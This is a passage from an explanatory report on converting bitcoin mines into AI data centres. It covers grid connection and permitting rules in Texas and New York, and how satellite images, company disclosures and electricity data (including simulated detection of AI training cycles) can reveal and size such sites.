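- The owner of a large site moves or adds a connection so that it joins a different circuit.

A miner that replaces 300 MW of mining machines with 300 MW of AI equipment does neither. Core Scientific's plan to add another 300 MW at Pecos exceeds the limit, as did its increase at Denton from 297 to 394 MW. An owner that added 74 MW would stay below it, though the local utility might still want its own study.

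A developer has less freedom before a project is connected. If the developer changes the type of load, ERCOT may require the transmission company to repeat some or all of the study. ERCOT's example is a data centre that becomes a hydrogen plant. A planned mine that becomes an AI campus is a smaller change, because both consist mainly of power electronics and ERCOT puts them in the same category. But new control systems or an earlier start date can also lead to another study, and ERCOT requires developers to report changes in the make-up of the load.

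The type of equipment matters because it affects how a site reacts to a fault. When lightning strikes a line, for example, the voltage may dip for a fraction of a second. Many computer loads then disconnect, and an AI hall may switch to its batteries. If several hundred megawatts of load disconnect at once, supply exceeds demand and the disturbance can spread. ERCOT has already recorded this at both mines and data centres, according to E&E News' *Texas advances major grid rules for data centers*.

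New rules described by ERCOT (2026) require large computing loads to stay connected while voltage and frequency remain within set ranges. A site that fails to do so could have to disconnect until its owner fixes the problem. When ERCOT first proposed the rules in 2025, it offered a limited exemption to sites with approval to switch on by 14 November of that year. Many old mines would meet that date, but a mine that replaces all its machines is no longer the site ERCOT approved. ERCOT explained at an industry workshop that a further proposal, still under review in June 2026, would set out what happens when an existing computing site makes such a change. Until Texas settles that proposal, a converted mine may avoid a full connection study but still have to supply new technical models.

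An existing connection has become more valuable as the Texas queue has grown. In November 2025, ERCOT counted 5,302 MW of large loads that had switched on since 2022. This was about 2% of the capacity in the connection process, which implies requests for roughly 265,000 MW. A new project can also change the study results for nearby projects, so utilities often had to repeat studies they had already started. A mine that is already running avoids this problem unless its owner wants more power.

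In June 2026, Texas began to study projects in batches instead of one at a time. According to ERCOT (2026), many projects with earlier approvals will count as "base load" and keep the capacity already allocated to them. The others compete for what remains. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* reports that the utility AEP Texas asks new projects for proof of site control, money for construction in advance and details of any duplicate requests elsewhere. The utility had 78 active data centre requests, totalling 52,000 MW.

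Texas regulators are writing a separate connection rule under Senate Bill 6. The draft summarised in Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update* (2026) covers new loads of 75 MW, additions of 75 MW at sites already above that size, and smaller sites that grow past 75 MW for the first time. If the state adopts that wording, the rule would cover a 60 MW mine that expands to 80 MW for an AI tenant, but not a 300 MW mine that grows to 320 MW.

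Elsewhere in the United States, the time saved depends on the region. In June 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission found that most grid operators' rules for connecting large loads were inadequate and told them to write new ones suited to their regions, Utility Dive reports. The commission has little authority over the Texas grid. A change of user can also require approval, even when the power lines stay the same. At Hawesville, Kentucky's regulator had to review TeraWulf's supply contract.

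### Does New York's permit pause apply to reused sites?

On 14 July 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, paused some state permits for data centres that use, or could use, 50 MW or more. The pause makes no exception for reused sites. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) explains that the pause covers both construction and expansion. It applies only to permits that the state's environmental agency has discretion to refuse, such as some wetlands, air and water permits. Towns can still issue their own permits.

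Nobody can be sure how long the pause will last. The governor's office expects it to end within a year, but the order ties the end to an environmental review by another state agency. The law firms Davis Wright Tremaine and Phillips Lytle (2026) found no deadline for that review in the order. Kosek and Lee write in *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction* (2026) that the agency must finish within 12 months, but they also call the one-year figure a target. The pause was still in force in October, according to *Hochul highlights data center permit pause, plans to protect utility customers* (2026).

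The order exempts buildings used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. An AI data centre in a former factory would not qualify, because the exemption depends on the building's present use. Asked about another project, one of Hochul's staff told Axios that the state expected the pause to affect any project that still needed discretionary permits. A reused site can therefore avoid the pause only if it already has those permits or doesn't need them.

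Khan said the buildings that TeraWulf has already leased at Lake Mariner were fully permitted and under construction. Earlier approvals for mining may also have helped the campus. Data Center Dynamics' *TeraWulf gets approval for more data centers at Lake Mariner campus* describes a local planning board's approval of four buildings that the company first intended for bitcoin mining but said it might convert to AI.

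TeraWulf's other New York project, at a closed coal plant in Lansing, is much less secure. The company wants to build a 300 to 400 MW data centre there and says the pause won't affect its schedule, because it never expected power before about 2029. Opponents told the Rochester Beacon that TeraWulf had no permits and had not submitted a complete plan. They also say a new power line would cross wetlands. If they are right about the wetlands, the project probably needs at least one of the paused permits, and the old plant's grid connection won't help it get one.

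Conversions inside an existing mine have the best chance of avoiding the pause. If the owner only refits a hall and needs no new discretionary permit, the state has no permit to withhold. But new generators may need an air permit, and new cooling equipment may need a water permit. Kosek and Lee point out that the environmental agency can ask any applicant whether its project involves a data centre, so an owner can't avoid the pause by describing the work as ordinary industrial construction. They think the order doesn't affect permit renewals for projects already under construction, but advise owners to check with the agency.

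New York's legislature has passed a stricter bill, which Hochul had not signed by late July. It would put a one-year pause on permits for most data centres above 20 MW, unless construction had already begun. A small mine outside the current pause could then have to wait too.

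## What can satellite images and public records show about a converted site?

Satellite images can show new halls, cooling units and generators at a converted site, and analysts can use the images to estimate how much power its computers could draw. The images can't show which chips are inside or who uses them. Those details come mostly from the companies involved, so outsiders tend to know most about sites owned by listed companies.

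### How Epoch AI finds and measures a data centre

Epoch AI compiles its catalogue of large AI data centres from images, permits and company statements. According to its *Methodology*, the search usually begins with a news story, a company announcement or a social media post. The New York Times, for instance, alerted the researchers to Amazon data centres in Mississippi. Once they knew the county, they scanned images of it, found a large area of freshly cleared land and matched the buildings there to an Amazon site they had already studied in Indiana. They find other sites by accident, as when they were looking for a Meta data centre in Ohio and came across two more that belonged to Amazon and Microsoft.

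The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* distinguishes data centres from warehouses and factories by their combination of cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation. It treats trucks and loading areas around the edges as signs of a warehouse. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, at ten metres per pixel, are detailed enough to track land clearing and new buildings. Counting fans requires commercial images at about 30 centimetres per pixel, which can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars each.

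Permits add detail that images lack. A data centre normally needs an air quality permit because its diesel generators pollute the air, and the application gives the number and size of the generators. Their total capacity is often close to the site's peak demand, though it is a less reliable guide at the largest AI sites.

Epoch AI then estimates the site's size in five steps:

1. Identify the type of cooling, count the units and measure their fans.
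2. Convert these measurements into cooling capacity, using a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products.
3. Divide by an allowance for heat from power supplies and lighting, which leaves the IT capacity.
4. Work out the likely chip type from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened.
5. Divide the IT capacity by the power each chip needs, including its share of servers and networking, and convert the result into H100-equivalents.

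For total site power, Epoch AI multiplies the IT capacity by 1.2 for the biggest technology companies and by 1.4 for most others.

In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at the group, says the team counts cooling units because it often has little other information about a site's power. At a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which implies a capacity of about 212 MW.

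Most estimates are less exact. Product specifications suggest that real cooling capacity can be half or double what the model predicts, partly because an image doesn't show how fast the fans are meant to turn. Where Epoch AI could compare its estimates with another figure, they fell between 77% and 118% of that figure. The group calculates that 80% of its estimates of IT capacity are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. But it adjusted the model to fit some of the figures it used for comparison, so the error at an unfamiliar site may be larger. At xAI's converted factory in Memphis, the estimates ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, while the published capacity was 300 MW.

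Misidentifying the type of cooling can cause a much bigger error. Epoch AI first estimated a Microsoft site in Wisconsin at an unrealistic 1,500 MW because it mistook air-cooled equipment for evaporative cooling towers. Amazon's standard data centres can lead to underestimates because they have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

Cooling equipment at an old mine may have been built for mining. Hut 8's Vega mine, for example, already has liquid cooling for about 200 MW of mining machines, so an analyst who counted its coolers could estimate a large IT capacity before any AI chips arrived. Epoch AI's method measures how much heat a site can remove, so the analyst needs other evidence that the heat comes from AI.

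### How much of the world's AI computing Epoch AI has found

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) described a catalogue of 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing power. A year later, the catalogue covered 96 sites in several countries, with a combined IT capacity of 15,100 MW. Epoch AI estimates that it covered 46% of the world's AI computing power on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%.

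Epoch AI's catalogue concentrates on large data centres that opened in 2024 or later, so a site missing from it isn't necessarily secret. Small conversions are among the sites most likely to be missing. The 96 sites in the catalogue average about 157 MW of IT capacity, while Riot's first AI hall at Rockdale has 25 MW. Epoch AI says that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing.

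### Lake Mariner

At its Lake Mariner campus, on the shore of Lake Ontario in New York, TeraWulf ran a bitcoin mine at an old coal plant and then built AI halls beside it. At the end of September 2025, the company reported 245 MW of mining and 22.5 MW of AI and similar computing. An outsider who knew only the site's total power could easily have missed the AI halls, which accounted for about a twelfth of it.

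Three larger halls, CB-3, CB-4 and CB-5, are for the AI host Fluidstack. The table follows the timeline in Epoch AI's *Anthropic Lake Mariner*, last updated on 24 August 2026. The last row combines Epoch AI's estimate for CB-3 with its forecasts for the other two.

| Date | CB-3, 42 MW | CB-4, 168 MW | CB-5, 168 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Land clearing begins | – | – |
| March 2026 | Shell and cooling complete | Shell unfinished, 17 cooling units on the roof | Outline of foundations |
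| July 2026 | Looks complete | Mostly complete, some generators missing | Shell complete, half the roof coolers in place |
| In full operation | May 2026 | October 2026 | March 2027 |

Images showed work starting on CB-3 before the public knew who would use it. Crews began clearing the land in June 2025, but TeraWulf did not announce its lease to Fluidstack until August (Shih, 2025, *TeraWulf to host FluidStack in data centre*).

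The evidence for when CB-3 began operating is less direct. In February 2026, TeraWulf said it expected to power up the hall by mid-May. Epoch AI commissioned a drone video that showed several cooling units running on 8 May, and concluded that the whole building was probably operating by the end of the month.

Outsiders can also use the images to check TeraWulf's schedule. The company expected CB-5 to have power by the end of 2026. Epoch AI compared progress there with CB-4 and Stargate Abilene, and forecast full operation three months later. TeraWulf had once scheduled CB-4 to start in July 2026, but on 23 July contractors were still installing its generators. Part of the hall could have been running by then, but the hall was not ready for a customer who expected full backup power.

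The power figures for the three halls probably come from the companies rather than from counting fans. CB-4 and CB-5 each have exactly four times the capacity of CB-3. Their 168 MW also matches Cipher's deal with Fluidstack at Barber Lake and, according to SiliconANGLE, a TeraWulf project with Fluidstack in Abernathy, Texas. The images of Lake Mariner therefore mainly confirm that the halls exist and show how far construction has progressed.

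Epoch AI's estimate of the computing power at Lake Mariner fell by more than half within six weeks because the later estimate covered fewer halls, not because any had closed. On 15 July, Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* listed 100 MW and 130,000 H100-equivalents in operation. The August entry listed 42 MW and 59,000 H100-equivalents, counting only Fluidstack's halls and leaving out two others leased to Core42, a subsidiary of the Emirati technology group G42.

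Epoch AI's forecast for CB-4 and CB-5 also fell by about half between July and August, from 916,000 H100-equivalents to 468,000, even though their power stayed at 336 MW. The July figures rose from about 1,400 H100-equivalents per megawatt in CB-3 to 3,100 in CB-5, presumably because Epoch AI expected newer chips in the later halls. In August it used about 1,400 for all three. Even perfect images of the buildings could not have shown which forecast was right.

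Working out who uses the chips takes even more guesswork. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the likely user because a trade publication suggested that Fluidstack would install Google's AI chips at Lake Mariner, and Anthropic had announced data centres with Fluidstack in New York. Lockwood, who lists Fluidstack's sites on his website, calls Anthropic's connection to River Bend "confirmed" but its connection to Lake Mariner "speculated". Epoch AI now lists AI XPV Platform as the chips' owner. If Epoch AI is right about both the user and the owner, TeraWulf has the site, Fluidstack leases the halls, AI XPV Platform owns the chips and Anthropic uses them.

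### What heat can reveal

An ordinary photograph can show that a hall is complete, but not whether the computers inside are running. Thermal images can help, because computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat.

On 16 December 2025, the British company SatVu (2025) released a thermal image, with a resolution of 3.5 metres, of a bitcoin mining company's flagship site at Rockdale. Warm rooftop cooling units, transformers and electrical yards stand out, so a viewer can tell which parts of the site are active.

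SatVu did not name the mine. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, an article from the same week, points to Riot's 700 MW facility. That is probably right, though another very large mine shares the old smelter site. The article adds that SatVu most likely took the image in 2023, because the satellite it used failed in December of that year. The image was therefore probably about two years old when SatVu described it as showing "near-real-time" activity.

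Riot signed its first AI lease at Rockdale in January 2026, so the image almost certainly shows only mining, but it could serve as a baseline. SatVu launched a replacement satellite in March 2026, and a new image might show heat coming from different parts of the site.

In thermal satellite images, where heat leaves a building is a better clue to what the machines compute than how much heat there is, because 100 MW of mining machines and 100 MW of AI chips give off the same amount. If the warm areas move from a mine's open walls to a new row of outdoor coolers, the owner has probably refitted the hall. This test would fail at a mine that already used liquid cooling. Most fans are also too small to count in thermal images, so an analyst would need a sharper ordinary photograph as well.

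Thermal images are more convincing as a check on whether a hall is in use. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a 50 MW hall at a campus called Vineland, with a reported start date of October 2025. Drone pictures from March 2026 show a finished building with all its rooftop cooling in place, but SynMax's thermal review found that it was not operating. The company sells this kind of monitoring, so it has an interest in such examples, but the finding shows how easily an outsider could count an idle hall as working capacity.

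Ordinary colour images can also sometimes show that a building is running. Satellites can record different colours at slightly different moments, so a turning fan leaves coloured smears. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA* uses these smears to conclude that one building at a Virginia site is running. Cryptocurrency mines have fans too, so the smears are evidence of a working AI data centre only if the analyst has already established what the building is for.

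### Can software find converted sites?

Searching for unknown sites by eye would take a lot of work, so several researchers have tried to automate it. Koopmanschap and Barten base their view that satellites reliably reveal data centres above 10 MW on an image classifier that the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer published in 2025. They report that it detected every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed four smaller ones, of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. One of the 0.5 MW sites was a university cluster.

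Those four were the only data centres below 10 MW in the sample, and none was between 3.2 and 10 MW. The size at which detection starts to fail could therefore be well below 10 MW.

Koopmanschap and Barten don't give the number of larger sites, so the perfect score is hard to interpret. A classifier that normally misses a quarter of data centres would still find all of them about once in 18 tries if there were ten, but almost never if there were 100.

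They also give no rate of false alarms and don't say whether Clymer tested the software on mines or factories. For converted sites this is the more serious gap, because a classifier might separate data centres from shops and houses perfectly and still label every bitcoin mine in Texas an AI data centre. Even if the software wrongly flagged only 1% of 100,000 industrial buildings, analysts would have 1,000 false leads to check. By comparison, Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of only 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide.

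Old industrial buildings also make cooling towers, one of the best visual clues, less useful for identifying a data centre. A facility with 10,000 H100s could fit in about 2,000 square metres, and a row of cooling towers beside a building that small would look odd. Koopmanschap and Barten cite US figures showing that only 3% of commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger buildings. The Memphis factory has about 73,000 square metres of floor, so cooling towers there would not stand out.

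A newer test suggests that general-purpose software is still poor at recognising data centres in satellite images. *Infra-Bench CLS* (2026) tested how well several AI models for satellite images could recognise ten kinds of infrastructure. With a simple classifier added, the best score for data centres was about 0.51 out of 1, compared with about 0.29 for an untrained baseline. The score combines the share of data centres the software finds with the share of its detections that are correct. Software that found half the data centres, and was right half the time when it flagged one, would score 0.5.

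The benchmark is a reason not to rely on Clymer's perfect score, which came from an unknown number of sites. The two results can both be right, because a classifier built for one task may do better, and large sites may be easier to identify than the benchmark's average example. The Federation of American Scientists says automatic detection is still mostly conceptual.

### New builds, rebuilds and conversions from above

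Images are best at showing construction, so how much they reveal depends on how much an owner has to build.

| Sign | New build | Rebuild | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared land | Often a large area | Some, beside or in place of old buildings | Little or none |
| Power line and substation | New | Already there, perhaps extended | Already there |
| Foundations and steel | Visible for months | Visible for months | Mostly absent |
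| Cooling units | New | New | New, unless the mine's are suitable |
| Backup generators | Usually new | Usually new | New if the tenant wants them |
| Heat | Appears for the first time | Moves to the new halls | May continue in the same building |

Free satellite images are often enough to spot a new build. In *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers*, Janosov used Sentinel-2 images to measure changes in the ground over several years. The images showed construction at 19 sites, and 14 had lost substantial vegetation, almost all of it within the site. Refitting a mine inside its existing hall would leave no such trace, because the land has already been cleared.

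A rebuild is nearly as visible as a new build once work starts. Lake Mariner already had power lines, but anyone with a recent image could see the foundations, shells and rooftop coolers. The Federation of American Scientists notes that analysts may be able to work out the number of computer racks from images of the foundations taken before the roof goes on. Analysts don't get that view in a conversion, because the roof is there from the start.

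Core Scientific's conversion at Denton changed the site visibly, because the company expanded it and demolished parts of the old mine. A 25 MW refit like Riot's at Rockdale could leave much less to see. One cooling tower at Google's Omaha site can handle about 30 MW of heat, so a refit of this size would need only one or two like it. The owner might instead install air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes also found on hospitals and hotels. Each provides about 300 tons of cooling, or roughly 1 MW, so the hall would need more than 25 of them. A row of that many chillers is much easier to notice than a single tower.

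Backup generators may be the best clue at a former mine, because most mines never had any. A long new row of them beside an old mining hall would suggest the owner has found a customer who can't tolerate outages. Their absence would prove little, because some tenants may accept interruptions or rely on batteries.

### Company disclosures

Public records can reveal details that images can't, such as the name of a site's tenant. US securities rules generally give a listed company four business days to report a major contract outside its ordinary business. A lease worth billions of dollars is clearly major for a miner, and its managers usually want investors to know about it anyway. TeraWulf's chief executive said the company had told investors in February 2026 to expect a large customer by about the middle of the year. In July, the company named Anthropic as the tenant at Hawesville.

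But listed companies can omit the tenant and even the site from their announcements. Hut 8 named neither for its December 2026 lease, and Riot hasn't named the AI lab at Rockdale and Corsicana. From such announcements, investors can judge whether the rent is attractive, but they can't tell which company is getting the computing power.

Satellite images could help identify Hut 8's site. If it is Vega, a series of thermal images might show the halls cooling when American Bitcoin's machines leave and warming again when the AI chips start running. Ordinary images might show new generators, even if the site could keep the mine's liquid cooling, but neither kind of image would identify the tenant.

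Disclosures can also become less useful when a site is sold. In July 2026, TeraWulf agreed to sell its 50.1% stake in the Abernathy project. Once the sale goes through, TeraWulf will have little reason to keep reporting on the site, and outsiders will depend on what the new owner, local officials and Fluidstack publish.

Private companies don't have to publish regular accounts, but their suppliers and neighbours may reveal a good deal about their sites. When xAI built its first data centre in Memphis, the city's utility published a satellite image marked with two substations and their capacities of 8 and 150 MW. An analyst could see a third substation about the same size as the larger one and estimate that it would also supply about 150 MW, which matched the utility's later plans. In Massena, the plans of NYDIG, a privately owned bitcoin company, became public because it needed the town's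 approval and because Alcoa, which owned the site, is publicly traded.

Company statements and permits also need checking against what is on the site. In April 2025, the developer Khazna announced that the steel structure of its new data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, was complete. An image taken less than three weeks earlier showed that the builders hadn't finished the foundations. In Memphis, xAI had permission for 15 gas turbines in 2025, but a flight over the site that spring showed 35. The company began removing the extra turbines after residents complained, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

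Outsiders knew where to look in both cases. They have much less to start from when a private company does a small conversion in its own building, because there may be no lease to announce, no new substation for the utility to describe and no land to clear. The owner would probably still need a building permit, but not every local government puts those online. An owner who added diesel generators would normally need an air permit too.

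## Can electricity data tell an AI cluster from a mine or a smelter?

Total electricity use can't distinguish an AI cluster from a bitcoin mine or a smelter, because all three can draw the same power day and night. Hourly readings can often identify a mine, since many miners switch off when electricity is expensive. Readings taken at least twice a second might reveal AI training, but researchers have shown this only in simulations, which did not include mines or smelters. Outsiders would also struggle to get any of these readings, because utilities and site owners rarely publish them and the US government doesn't regularly survey mines or data centres.

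### Total consumption

A site that draws a constant 10 MW uses 87,600 MWh a year, about as much as 8,100 American homes. A utility can hardly miss a customer that large. It can also see that the load barely changes between day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much more power during working hours. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how an investigator could search utility records for loads that are large, continuous and flat.

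Besides AI data centres, the search would find mines, smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants, and perhaps some large hospitals and university campuses. Many of these customers are bigger than the AI sites an investigator might be looking for. The 101 American mines whose capacity EIA could establish in 2024 averaged about 100 MW each. Lowering the search threshold to 1 MW, enough for roughly 1,000 H100s, would add hotels, cold-storage warehouses and supermarkets.

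Reuse makes the total even less informative, because the new user may draw about as much as the old one, as at Hawesville. The share of its connection that a site uses doesn't help much either. EIA assumed that mines average about 80% of their maximum power, though it had information from only a few. Hut 8's two AI campuses would draw about 86% of their grid capacity at full load, by the estimate used earlier.

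Changes in a site's electricity consumption are a better clue than the level. When an owner clears out a mine to convert it, consumption falls almost to nothing, then rises in steps as the AI halls open. At Denton, AI capacity took 14 months to grow from 8 to 262 MW. Consumption also drops when a miner replaces old machines with new ones, but probably for a much shorter time.

EIA tracked five small power plants in Montana, New York and Pennsylvania where cryptocurrency miners had set up. From 2021, the plants' combined output rose sharply and they used a growing share of it on site. But EIA needed press articles and company reports to link the plants to mining, because the electricity figures alone would have fitted any large new customer, including an AI cluster.

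### Hourly patterns

Hourly electricity readings show how a site reacts to prices, heat and emergencies, but few owners publish them. A comparison therefore has to rely mainly on what each business can afford to do.

Miners react most to prices. EIA reports that they use less electricity when wholesale prices rise, and that many join programmes that reward large customers for switching off when demand peaks. One such programme in Texas had enlisted up to 1,530 MW by early 2024, and miners were among the main participants. According to the Congressional Research Service, miners in Texas can also resell electricity at a profit when prices are high.

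With bitcoin at $56,000, machines like those American Bitcoin is removing from Hut 8's site earn about $87 per MWh, so a miner loses money by running them when power costs more than that. An AI data centre earns roughly thirty times as much per MWh on the Carnegie study's figures, so its operator would keep running through all but the most extreme price spikes. An analyst with a year of hourly readings could check the hours when wholesale power cost a few hundred dollars per MWh, when a mine should usually be off and an AI cluster should be on.

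A smelter's operator can't vary the load with prices in this way because the pots would freeze, so the load should stay almost flat for months. A restart would also be distinctively slow. One pot running at 4.5 volts and 200,000 amps draws 0.9 MW, so restarting one or two a day would raise the load by only 1-2 MW a day, while a mine could return to full power within hours.

On an hourly chart, AI training should look much like a smelter, because a large training run keeps its chips busy for days or months. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) cites research which found that temperature changes alter training speed by only 1-2% over a day. Overheating chips and congested network links can slow a run by tens of per cent, for tens of seconds to hours. The chart would probably show a nearly level line with occasional dips at irregular times.

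Running a trained model for users (inference) probably produces a less even load, because most services have fewer users at night. But the operator can fill the quiet hours with non-urgent work, such as evaluating a model on test questions.

| Use of the site | Normal pattern | When power costs a few hundred dollars per MWh | On a hot afternoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine exposed to market prices | Flat, with sudden cuts | Mostly off | Often off, because prices are high |
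| Smelter | Flat for months | On | Little change |
| AI training | Nearly flat, with irregular dips | On | Slightly higher, because of cooling |
| AI inference | Probably follows users | On | Slightly higher, because of cooling |

The price test won't work everywhere. A miner with a cheap fixed-price contract and no right to resell the power has little reason to switch off when prices spike. An AI site with an interruptible contract may also switch to its own generators during a grid emergency, and the utility's meter would show the same sudden drop as at a mine. Over a year, though, a miner should cut its use during many ordinary price spikes, while the AI site would stop drawing grid power only in the rare hours when the grid was short of it.

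Hourly data are weakest at distinguishing a smelter from a training cluster, but a photograph of the site would usually show which it is. A declared mine that never cuts its power use when prices are high is harder to explain, and an investigator would need to see its power contract before drawing any conclusion.

### Patterns within a second

Power use during AI training typically rises and falls about once a second, too fast for hourly readings to show. Training software splits the data among thousands of chips. The chips calculate how the model should change, then exchange and combine their results before the next round starts. During the exchange they do less arithmetic, and their power use drops by about 30%. A round typically lasts about a second, and the chips spend 55-80% of that time calculating. If they drew 100 MW while calculating, they would draw about 70 MW during the exchange.

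The swing is large because the power draw of all the chips rises and falls together. With 10,000 chips in sync, the total swing is 10,000 times that of one chip. If the chips fluctuated independently, the fluctuations would partly cancel out and the total would be only about 100 times that of one chip, because it would grow with the square root of the number of chips. When Kimpson and colleagues measured a single chip training alone, the cycle was barely visible, at a few watts out of about 370 watts.

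A mine shouldn't have this rhythm. Its machines make guesses without waiting for each other, so the fluctuations in their power draw should largely cancel out. A smelter runs on a steady direct current, and there is no obvious reason for its power draw to pulse once a second either.

Kimpson and colleagues tested whether a power meter could detect the training rhythm. They had no recordings from a real AI data centre, so they simulated them. They used a model that Ko and Zhu had built to study grid stability for training, and a model of their own for inference. In each simulated data centre, one main job had 90% of the peak computing load and eight smaller training jobs shared the rest. They compared 200 five-minute recordings in which the main job was training with 200 in which it was inference, and repeated this for different amounts of drift in the training rhythm.

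Their detector adapts a method from sonar and gravitational-wave searches. It cuts a recording into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures the strength of the power swings at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. Then it looks for a strong frequency that persists from one piece to the next. Real training speeds up and slows down a little, so the detector allows the frequency to drift gradually but penalises jumps. A recording that scores above a threshold counts as training, and the researchers set that threshold so that the detector would wrongly flag 1% of the inference recordings.

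The detector found every undisguised training run when the rhythm drifted moderately, and 96% when it drifted most. A simpler test that looks for one fixed frequency found 98% of perfectly steady runs but only 23% of those with moderate drift. No test could have beaten the detector by more than four percentage points.

The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Averaging over a full second hides a one-second cycle, because every reading covers one complete rise and fall. A billing meter that records consumption every 15 minutes averages over about 900 cycles, so utilities can't run this test on the data they already have.

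A 1% error rate would also produce about three false alarms a day at an innocent site if each five-minute window counted separately, because a day contains 288 of them. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also tried a rule that accumulates evidence across windows, designed to flag no more than one innocent site in 1,000, however long the meter runs. In 2,000 simulated days of innocent use, it raised three false alarms.

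All of these detection rates come from simulated data, which is their main weakness. Ko and Zhu based their training model on published measurements, but they could only check that its output looked realistic, because companies keep facility recordings private. Nobody has checked the inference model against real recordings. Kimpson and colleagues plan to test the detector on a real multi-chip system, where the results could be considerably different.

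The simulations also don't show whether the detector can tell training from mining or smelting. It reacts to any lasting cycle in the right frequency range, whatever the cause. Kimpson and colleagues found that the power controls on a single Nvidia A100 chip produced a cycle that repeated 0.31-0.45 times a second. Some kinds of inference, and ordinary computing jobs that repeat a loop, might also trigger the detector. The fans at a mine or the current controls at a smelter could produce cycles too, but someone would have to record the power at working sites to find out.

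At a converted site, AI may account for only part of the load. In the simulations, the detector found every run even when the main training job made up a fifth of the computing load. At Lake Mariner in September 2025, AI's share of the load was about a twelfth. The simulations included neither a share that small nor a background of mining machines.

If the method works on real sites, a clear one-second cycle at a declared mine would be a good reason for an inspection. The absence of a cycle would mean much less, because a hall that runs inference for users may not have one either. Operators could sometimes hide training, but Kimpson and colleagues estimate that the most effective approaches would take roughly two to four times as much computing for the same result.

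The method also requires an independent meter at the site, protected against tampering. An inspector could clamp one onto the cable that feeds an existing building, but only with legal authority or the owner's consent. Inspectors can therefore use the method only to check sites they already know about.

Kimpson and colleagues also cite an experiment on real hardware that included non-AI work. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around a chip's power cables and took about ten million readings a second. They separated training from inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. This is better evidence than a simulation, but the method requires access to the inside of the servers, which the owner of a supposed mine would be unlikely to offer.

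### Checking a mine's electricity against its bitcoin

A mine turns electricity into bitcoin at a fairly predictable rate, so an analyst can check whether its output fits its power use. The calculation takes three steps:

1. Divide the mine's power in megawatts by its machines' efficiency in joules per terahash, where a terahash is a trillion guesses. The result is the mine's hashrate in EH/s.
2. Divide that by the hashrate of the whole network to get the mine's share.
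3. Multiply the share by 450, the number of new bitcoin a day. Miners add about 144 blocks a day, each worth 3.125 bitcoin before fees.

A 100 MW mine whose machines use 17 joules per terahash would produce about 5.9 EH/s. On a network of 900 EH/s, that is 0.65% of the total and would earn about 2.9 bitcoin a day. If 4% of the power goes to fans and other overhead, as some miners report, the mine would earn about 2.8.

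The answer depends heavily on the figure of 17, which is an assumption about a fairly modern fleet. The table compares it with the figures for three machines described by the Congressional Research Service and for the machines that American Bitcoin is moving.

| Machines | Joules per terahash | EH/s from 100 MW | Bitcoin a day at 900 EH/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antminer S9, an old model | 98 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
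| Whatsminer M50S | 26 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| Antminer S19 XP Hyd | 20.8 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Assumed modern fleet | 17 | 5.9 | 2.9 |
| American Bitcoin's machines | 13.4 | 7.5 | 3.7 |

An analyst who assumed 17 joules per terahash for machines that really used 13.4 would calculate that the machines needed 100 MW to produce 5.9 EH/s, when 79 MW would be enough. The other 21 MW could power roughly 11,000 H100s after allowing for cooling and reserve. The check is much more useful if the miner also discloses its machine models.

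The network's hashrate also changes. Daily estimates for March 2026 ranged from 840 to 1,600 EH/s, according to the Congressional Research Service. At 17 joules per terahash, a 100 MW mine would earn 3.2 bitcoin a day at the bottom of that range and 1.7 at the top. Daily estimates are noisy because they depend on how quickly new blocks appear, which varies by chance, so an average over several weeks is safer to use. The average for early August, about 903 EH/s, is close to the round number used here. The next halving will also cut the expected output in half.

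Metered energy is a better starting point than the size of the connection, because many mines switch off for part of the time. On the same assumptions, one bitcoin takes about 816 MWh to mine. Riot mined 1,637 bitcoin in the third quarter of 2026, which would have taken about 1.3 million MWh, or roughly 600 MW on average. The average would be about 480 MW with American Bitcoin's machines and about 740 MW with the S19 XP Hyd. If Riot's mines had used much more electricity than its actual machines needed, an analyst would have reason to ask what else was using it.

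An innocent explanation is always possible. Old machines break down or slow in the heat, and the income of a mine that works alone depends partly on luck. A 100 MW mine should win about 28 blocks a month, but chance would often move that number up or down by five. Most miners avoid these swings by joining a pool, which combines their machines and shares out the income.

Pooling also limits the check to miners who publish or prove their output, because the public ledger shows payments to the pool that found a block but not which mine did the work. Listed miners such as Riot publish their production, usually for the whole company, but private miners can keep theirs secret. A miner could ask its pool to confirm its hashrate, but the pool would not know where the machines were, so an inspector would have to match the pool's records to a meter at the site.

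A similar check works for a smelter because it has to ship its metal. At about 14.8 MWh per tonne, the Hawesville smelter's full output of 250,000 tonnes a year would have needed an average of about 420 MW, reasonably close to the 480 MW it reportedly drew. AI clusters have no public output from which anyone can estimate their electricity use.

### Who holds the data

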